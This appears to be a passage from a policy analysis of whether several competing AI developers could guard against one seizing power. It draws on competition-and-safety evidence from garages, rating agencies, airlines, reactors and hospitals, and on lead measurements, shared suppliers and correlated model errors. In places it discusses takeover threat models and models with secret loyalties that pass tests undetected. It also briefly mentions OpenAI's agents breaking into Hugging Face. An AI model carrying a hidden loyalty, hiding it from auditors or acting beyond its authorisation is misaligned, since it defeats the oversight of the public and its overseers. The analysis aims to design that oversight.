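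METR, an outside organization, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It separately concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

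Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress and AI research automation plausibly explains much of it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its commitments about competitors use much the same threshold. But OpenAI is so close that Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, so its first promise to delay, which depends on having one, would not apply. The second would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence that its competitors' safeguards were adequate.

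Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is a good safety reason, because faster AI research could intensify the race, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose when it redacts its own risk reports, and to share unredacted versions with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see them. One advantage of shared oversight over publication is that a public inspector could see the evidence without passing it to competitors.

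### Rivalry, ambition or investors

A merger would remove only the haste caused by competition with rivals. The new owner might still want glory or profit, and its investors might still want a return. Judging what a merger would achieve therefore requires separating the effect of rivalry from the effects of these other motives, and few of the observations make that possible.

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it had few close rivals, but later tested some models for only days, when it had several. Competition may explain the change. A change in personal ambition is unlikely to, because the company had the same chief executive throughout. But its investors had also committed far more money by then, and it was releasing models more often. The launch of GPT-4o is more specific evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI held it the day before Google's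 annual developer conference, and a company trying only to please investors would have had less reason to choose that day.

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, though executives have an obvious reason to blame competitors for an unpopular decision. A better test would be whether Anthropic kept its promise to delay when it had a clear lead. If it did, that would suggest that competition had been the main obstacle to caution, whereas ambition or money would be the likelier explanation if it found a reason to continue.

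Other changes appear to have little to do with rivals. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a stricter security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, eight days before releasing its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that such insiders did not significantly affect the risks in question, and it did not mention competitors. A sole developer facing a deadline could have made the same change.

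Regulators could easily collect better evidence by requiring every developer to record when it started and finished testing each model, which tests it dropped, and when it set the release date. Researchers could then check whether a company tests its models for less time after a competitor announces a launch than after raising money from investors.

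## What competition did to safety in other industries

The effect of competition is easier to isolate in other industries than in AI, because a new law, a sale or a new rival sometimes changed the competitive pressure on some companies but not on others. Economists call these events natural experiments. Standards fell under competition in some of them and held steady or improved in others.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

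New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. The state fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages can't compete on price but can compete on leniency. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them may keep their repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year per driver.

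*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, counting the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage and adjusting for the cars' model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by a little less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising with further rivals up to at least the fifth.

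Three comparisons suggest that garages with more rivals nearby pass more cars because they cheat, rather than for innocent reasons. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when rivals were nearby. The effect of competition on pass rates was strong for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost absent for newer ones. It was also close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

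Each nearby rival raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. Most garages that closed had been testing cars for less than two years, so newcomers needed customers badly. The state did try to catch cheats. It carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay them, and investors use the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

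*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's market share rose. A typical difference in Fitch's share (14 percentage points) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine when the paper compares each company only with itself over time.

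The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings. When Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that a credit rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to profit from it later, and that a new rival reduces those profits. Reputation is also a weak restraint when mistakes take years to show, as they do when a borrower defaults long after being rated.

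Other researchers dispute the result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. The evidence that competition corrupts inspectors is therefore stronger for the garages than for the rating agencies.

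### Airlines short of money

Competition could also reduce safety by leaving companies with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its operating profit as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7.4 percent lower. For an airline with an average record in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

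The main estimate is only marginally statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so the pattern is not just a result of good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines and unclear among the largest. Rose suggests that federal inspectors may have left the largest airlines less freedom to cut safety spending, or that those airlines could borrow more easily.

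This evidence is about profit rather than the number of competitors. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. More competition could make flying more dangerous by lowering airlines' profits, but only if inspectors failed to make up for it.

According to Brigham Young University, a later study by Madsen found a more complicated relationship between finances and safety at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Accidents were most likely at airlines close to their target, perhaps because a small saving on maintenance could get them there.

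Both findings matter for a law that pays to keep a second AI developer in business. The developer that needs the money will usually be the weakest, and if the subsidy barely covers its training runs, it could easily save money by cutting safety research. The government could reduce this risk by reserving part of the money for safety work and checking how the developer spends it.

### Reactors sold to competitive owners

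In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, power companies sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors. The old owners had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new ones sold electricity at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest over the same years. After the sales, fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned changes in power all fell, although such events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The reactors that were sold also produced more electricity.

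A likely reason is that a reactor costs little to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. Hausman (2014) explains in a London School of Economics blog article that this incentive for safety depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. It might not work at a plant that is about to close for good, because the owner has few future profits to protect.

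Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, redid the analysis of unplanned shutdowns, correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that the sales made the reactors less safe.

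The sales also concentrated ownership of the reactors. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most nuclear companies had once owned one or two reactors, but after deregulation the three largest controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Because the reactors faced more competition from other power stations while the number of owners fell, the results are weak evidence about whether several nuclear operators are safer than one.

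Neither study could measure the risk of a catastrophe. If, for example, each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous accident every year, fifty reactors running for ten years would have about a 5 percent chance of one. If the new owners doubled that risk, the chance would rise to about 10 percent, and the most likely outcome would still be no accident. Researchers therefore have to track minor failures and assume that the risk of catastrophe rises and falls with them. That assumption is shakier for AI, because a developer could greatly reduce its chatbot's everyday mistakes while training a more capable model that it could not control.

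### Hospitals competing at fixed prices

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals under two sets of rules. Before 2006, local health bodies negotiated prices with hospitals and usually decided where patients went. From 2006, patients could choose among at least five hospitals, and the government fixed the price of each treatment. A hospital could then attract patients only by offering better or faster care. A new booking system showed waiting times, and from 2007 a public website published information such as death rates.

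*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared about 160 hospitals before and after the change. Under the old rules, death rates were higher where several hospitals were close together than where one dominated, but the pattern reversed under the new rules. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016), citing the published version of the paper, reports that 30-day survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Spending per patient did not measurably increase.

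A critic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, thinks the benefit of competition was marginal at best and that this work overstated it, because routine hospital records cannot fully account for how ill the patients were. American studies of hospitals with fixed prices also disagree with each other. Gaynor and colleagues list several that found heart attack patients were more likely to survive where hospitals competed, one from the Los Angeles area that found they were less likely to, and one that found no effect on deaths overall.

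New York's garages also competed at fixed prices, but with the opposite result. Hospitals and garages could not attract customers by cutting prices, so they had to offer something else. Patients wanted to survive, which the government also wanted, but drivers wanted certificates that the government would have refused them.

A limit on the pace of AI development that applied to all developers could redirect competition in the same way. Developers who could no longer win customers by releasing a stronger model first might instead offer a more reliable one. They might also offer one that refuses fewer requests, which some customers would prefer even if it made misuse easier. The limit would therefore work better alongside minimum standards for safeguards.

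### Separate nuclear operators under shared oversight

The American nuclear industry has an arrangement much like the one this proposal would create for AI. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. The operators remained separate companies, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to regulate them all.

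Nuclear operators cooperated because one company's accident could ruin the others. According to the Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Three Mile Island brought nuclear development to a halt. This included development by companies that had done nothing wrong. The operators also insured one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than that policy covers, every operator has to contribute. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of federal nuclear regulators, calls the arrangement "a suicide pact". *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the total cover at about $660 million, most of which would have come from the other operators.

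INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who know where problems tend to occur and what a careless operator might try to hide. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives of the member companies learn them, so a manager with a bad plant has to face people whose businesses the plant endangers. Michael Morris, who chaired a company that owned a nuclear plant, told the Claims Journal that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

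Operators also face financial pressure, because their mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO is backed by the NRC, which, as GAO explains, licenses and inspects plants and can fine the companies that run them. The NRC can also close a plant, as it did in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years with little effect, but its criticism was much more persuasive once the reactor was shut down and losing money. INPO then sent the owner a damning report, and the company's top executives soon left.

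The industry's record improved a great deal. According to the Claims Journal, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent in the years before 2010. Not all of this improvement can be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Every American operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants.

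The two layers of oversight are also less separate than they look. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that the NRC had in effect delegated some authority over training programmes to INPO. The two bodies jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. E&E News reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is strong. But that culture developed under a regulator that inspected plants closely, so its strength is a poor reason to inspect them less.

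AI developers would find it harder than nuclear operators did to run a body like INPO. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so an engineer could show a visitor from another company how to prevent a fault without risking the loss of customers. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods. An accident at one may even help the others, since a customer worried by the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could have switched to Claude.

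A law could make AI developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. Each would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. But paying for a large accident could bankrupt the weakest developer and leave the country with too few to meet a plurality requirement. Setting contributions in proportion to revenue would reduce that danger. Legislators would also have to decide how much the developers owed in total. The Price-Anderson Act limits what operators must pay, and Hausman argues that this limit leaves them with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

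### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Competition did less harm to safety where customers wanted what the public wanted, where companies lost money when something went wrong, and where inspectors had real power.

| Case | What customers wanted | Who paid for a failure | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | A pass | People who breathed the exhaust | Audits that missed much of the cheating | More polluting cars passed |
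| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | Little for most of the period | Less accurate ratings, though later work disputes this |
| Nuclear reactors | Cheap, steady power | The owner for a shutdown, mostly others for a catastrophe | A regulator that could close a plant | No visible harm |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Survival and short waits | Patients, and hospitals that lost them | Published results and government standards | Fewer deaths, though critics dispute how many |

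Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. A business notices when a model writes faulty code or deletes its files, and can switch to another developer. But it cannot see whether the model has a secret loyalty, or how well the developer guards a stronger, unreleased model. Some customers also resemble New York's drivers, because they would like a model with weaker safeguards.

Developers suffer some of the consequences of their failures. OpenAI had to slow its work after the Hugging Face attack, and California's lawsuit may harm it further. But most of the harm from a serious loss of control would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer, and a company can lose no more than it owns. A developer close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, like the reactor owner who is about to close a plant.

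AI oversight falls furthest short of nuclear regulation on inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, whereas the White House accord is voluntary and California's SB 53 relies on small fines. Amodei's plan would come much closer to the nuclear model because it would let the government block an AI model.

Competition will probably reduce the faults that customers notice, as it does for the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. The nuclear industry also needed a regulator and a system of shared liability to guard against rare disasters.

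The examples of garages and rating agencies apply more directly to the companies that audit AI developers than to the developers themselves, because both were paid by the customers they judged. If a developer could choose and pay its own auditor under the accord, or its own private assurer under ARI's plan, several such firms might be worse than one, since each would know that a strict report could send the developer to a competitor.

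A regulator can keep several assurers and remove most of this pressure by assigning them to developers and paying them from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar system for factory pollution in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other auditors recheck part of their work. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories, as was usual, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

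The regulator would also have to decide where to send its best inspectors. To limit single-actor risk, the obvious choice is the leading developer, because it has the strongest models. But the evidence suggests that carelessness is more likely in weaker businesses, such as the new garages with rivals nearby, the smaller airlines with poor profits and, if Hausman is right, reactors about to close. A plurality requirement would tend to keep weaker developers in the market, so inspectors who concentrated on the leader could miss the developer most tempted to neglect safety.

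## Whether rivals could detect and stop a leader

A developer that survives on subsidies may be much less capable than the leader. To help stop a takeover, a rival has to be close enough to the leader in capability to understand its systems and defend against them. It also has to know what the leader has built, and be free of any owner or supplier that could keep it from acting.

### How close the rivals are

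The three leading companies' public models are too close to rank reliably. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. Each score had a margin of error 10 to 12 points wide, so any of the three could have been ahead.

Rankings from November 2026 disagree about who leads. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the first week of the month, with 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Less than three weeks later, Parekh had Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 174 on a different scale and did not count Google as a contender. If a law gave special duties to "the leader", the choice of index could determine which company had those duties.

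The lead over open-weight models is easier to see. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

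Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. A regulator measuring the lead would need to keep its own questions secret.

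A developer months behind the leader can still have dangerous or useful skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A rival with that ability could find some of the flaws a leader might exploit, though perhaps not the hardest ones.

### What a lead of six months is worth

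METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a follower reaches each level L months after the leader, and horizons double every T months, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

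2^(L/T).

With a six-month lead, the leader's time horizon is then about 3.2 times the follower's. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, roughly the most that public models have reached on METR's newer tasks, the follower's is about 8.5 hours. The table shows how the same lead produces a larger ratio as progress speeds up. The first column uses the doubling time METR gave for the long-run trend in January 2026, and the last column shows a hypothetical case in which progress is twice as fast as now.

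| Lead | Doubling every 6.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 10 times | about 100 times |

A company whose AI can handle tasks 3.2 times as long does not have 3.2 times as much power. METR (2026) warned in January that doubling an AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, does not double the amount of work people can hand over to it, because a stronger model may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Time horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas seizing power would require money, equipment and cooperation from other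 people.

The estimates for individual models are imprecise too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. With a 10 percent error in either direction, a six-month lead would make the leader's time horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times as long as its rival's. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

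A modest advantage could still be decisive for a particular task. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. If METR's horizons applied to hacking, a leader with a 27-hour horizon would usually succeed at an attack of that length, while a follower with an 8.5-hour horizon would usually fail. Neither horizon measures the ability to build an army of drones.

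*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) questions whether even the software figures describe real work. It compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecasts gave time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google did. The leader could still be far ahead, since both leader and follower may do worse in practice. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and slower growth would make each month of lead less valuable.

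### How a lead of months could become dominance

In June 2026, Cotra considered what happens when AI does most of the research that improves AI. If this made progress ten times as fast, a follower might still reach each level three months after the leader, but in those three months the leader would advance as far as it used to in thirty. At today's doubling time, thirty months of progress multiplies the time horizon by more than 300. METR cautions against reading much into horizons that long, but the gap would clearly be much wider than today's.

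Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use such a gap. It could sell its AI to the police and the military, which would have no other system able to defend against that AI. "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from ..." Cotra writes. If the company had trained the AI to obey the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

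Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of conflict between AI systems shows why a constant lead becomes more dangerous as AI speeds up both attack and defence. In their safer example, an attack takes 30 units of time to prepare and a defence takes 3, so a defender who starts 15 units late is usually ready first. If AI halves both preparation times but the delay stays the same, the attack takes 15 units and the defender needs 16.5, which is usually too late. In this example, any speed-up of more than 1.8 times reverses the result.

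AI may speed up some kinds of attack more than others. Finding software flaws could become ten times faster, but a factory still takes months to build, and satellites and neighbours can see it. Rivals and governments would therefore have more warning of a takeover that required new weapons than of one that required only hacking or persuasion.

By November there was evidence that the acceleration had begun. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra works out how much this implies for the researchers themselves:

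- Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each had contributed half, and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
- Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.
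- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sustaining the faster pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

If only the leader sped up, its lead would also grow in calendar time. If a company started three months ahead and then doubled its pace for a year while its rival's pace stayed the same, it would finish 15 months ahead, meaning the rival would need 15 months to reach the same point. November's public rankings do not show a gap like this. Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too, or the gains may be in models that outsiders cannot test.

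A law could interrupt this process when a developer uses its newest model to build the next one. Amodei's waiting period would do that directly. Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would let rivals use the same model for research, though they might lack the chips to run as many copies. A follower with more chips could also partly catch up, since half the work in Cotra's calculation depends on experiments.

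### What rivals, staff and inspectors can see

A rival can buy access to the leader's products, read its research and notice whom it hires, but it cannot test a model that the leader has not released. For example, if Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 internally for two months before releasing it, the four-month gap that AISI reported between it and GLM-5.2 would really have been six months, unless GLM-5.2's developer had also held its model back.

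Large training runs are partly visible because cloud companies know how many chips a customer uses. But better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with less computing power, so anyone who looked only for enormous runs could miss an important one.

A developer's own staff see much more than its rivals do. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that group who noticed a suspicious training run would have to rely on more general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections will help less as AI systems take over the research, because fewer people will be there to notice problems.

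Outside inspectors see what the company agrees to show them and can publish what it agrees to release. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR was allowed to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the company had redacted evidence, and say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. A public inspector would need at least these rights, along with the power to demand evidence that a company would rather not show.

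Several duties to report to such an inspector would make a growing lead easier to detect:

- Developers would run the inspector's private tests on each stronger model within days of first using it internally, so that the inspector could count the lead from that date instead of the release date.
- They would report how they divide their computing power among customers, safety work and research. A sudden shift towards research could be the first sign that a company was trying to pull away.
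- They would keep records of who uses the strongest models and for what, stored where executives could not alter them.
- They would let staff and outside evaluators contact the inspector without permission.

Cotra would also require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing whom the models obey. Cotra notes that a third party would have to verify compliance. Test scores would not be enough, because a model with a secret loyalty could score as well as an honest one.

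Rivals should not receive most of this information, because it could speed up their research or help them run a cartel. The inspector could tell them only that the lead had passed a set number of months, and warn them of any attack methods they needed to defend against. Fast reporting would also make restraint easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. A rival may lawfully repair software, warn officials and offer the government a replacement for the leader's systems, but it may not break into the leader's computers or shut down its models. Only a government can order a developer to stop. If a regulator took three months to decide, a leader moving at ten times today's speed would meanwhile make thirty months of progress at today's pace. Lawmakers would therefore need to decide in advance what happens when the lead passes the limit.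 For example, they could require the leader to pause internal use of its newest model until the inspector has examined it.

### Shared investors, clouds and chips

Rivals are less likely to restrain a leader if the same companies own or supply them all. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of their partners' equity or revenue, and in some cases to be consulted or have some control. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information.

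At that time, the two developers at least had different backers, but they soon came to share some. Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, agreed the following month to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the same deal. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. The table shows these links.

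| Company | Link to OpenAI | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investor, cloud supplier | Investor, cloud supplier |
| Amazon | Investor, cloud supplier | Investor, cloud and chip supplier |
| Nvidia | Investor, chip supplier | Investor, chip supplier |
| Google | Cloud supplier and competitor | Investor, cloud and chip supplier, and competitor |

Google is the most awkward case for a plurality requirement because it is a frontier developer that partly owns and supplies another, Anthropic. According to court filings that The New York Times reported in March 2025, Google held 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. That stake would not let Google direct Anthropic, but Google would profit from Anthropic's success and so might have less reason to expose a fault in Claude.

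Economists disagree about how much shared shareholders reduce competition between companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that fares on the average American airline route were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors held stakes in several airlines. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the question and found no such effect. Even if the first study is right, competing less on fares is very different from helping a competitor seize power. An investor with money in two AI developers would also lose a great deal if one destroyed the other.

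A supplier that can switch off a developer is a more serious problem than a passive investor. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which disappeared from the internet for about a month. A frontier developer would find it much harder to move than Parler did, because few clouds have enough suitable chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced this danger by renting from several suppliers, but often the same ones. If a leader, or a government acting on its behalf, could influence two or three cloud companies, it could disable most of the leader's competitors.

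Shared suppliers can also cause several AI developers' services to fail at the same time by accident. On 18 November 2025 a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic, and many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude. Having two AI developers would be a poor safeguard for a military that could lose access to both in this way.

Frontier developers also depend on the same chip suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. An interruption at either would eventually affect every frontier developer, but chips already in data centres would keep working, so developers would have months to respond. They would lose that time if governments adopted chips that stop working without a renewed licence, as in Aguirre's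 plan for enforcing a ban.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers with separate owners and suppliers may still build similar AI, because they train on much of the same text and some also train on output from rivals' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

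Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity by comparing how often two models agree (O) with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy (E):

(O − E)/(1 − E).

The adjustment matters because two good models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. They would agree about 81 percent of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agreed 90 percent of the time, their similarity would be about 0.46, where 0 means unrelated mistakes and 1 means identical answers. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as their capabilities increased, and that a model asked to grade others gave higher marks to those similar to itself. This bias would make it a worse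 auditor.

Both studies mainly used questions with known answers. Finding a secret loyalty is a different task, and auditors with different methods might do it well even if their models made the same mistakes on chemistry questions. Nobody has measured how often two frontier developers would overlook the same loyalty, so the following figures are assumptions.

Suppose that each of two auditors misses a secret loyalty 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

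0.3² + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.216,

or about 22 percent. The second auditor then provides only 40 percent of the improvement that an independent one would. (This 0.6 is not the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found, which measures agreement among wrong answers.)

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. In the table's correlated case, the auditors are assumed to all share one judgement 60 percent of the time and to judge independently otherwise.

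| Auditors | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 22% |
| 3 | 3% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 18% |

In the correlated case, the chance of missing the loyalty never falls below 18 percent, however many auditors there are. A weaker auditor with different blind spots could be more useful. Even one that missed 70 percent of loyalties would reduce the joint failure rate to 21 percent if its errors were independent of the first auditor's. A government choosing which additional developer to support might prefer one with unusual training data and methods to a slightly stronger one that resembled the leader.

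### What a legal test of independence would have to measure

Existing merger law covers only part of the problem because it applies when a deal changes who controls a company. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The authority saw no recent change of control, so it did not investigate the partnership as a merger. Regulators enforcing a plurality requirement would need to determine whether a company is independent now, even if nothing has changed for years.

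The test for control would have to count contractual rights as well as shares. A cloud company with no votes in a developer might still be able to block a sale, demand technical information or choose where the developer trains its models. The EU's merger rules offer suitable wording, since they define control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" through rights, contracts or any other means. The AI test would also have to cover an actor with less than decisive influence over several developers at once.

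A regulator could measure dependence on suppliers by asking how long each developer could keep its main models running and continue its safety research if its largest supplier cut it off. A developer with enough chips of its own to last six months would pass more easily than one that rented everything by the hour. Banks already face similar stress tests. The regulator could then run the same test on pairs of developers to find any company whose refusal to supply would disable both.

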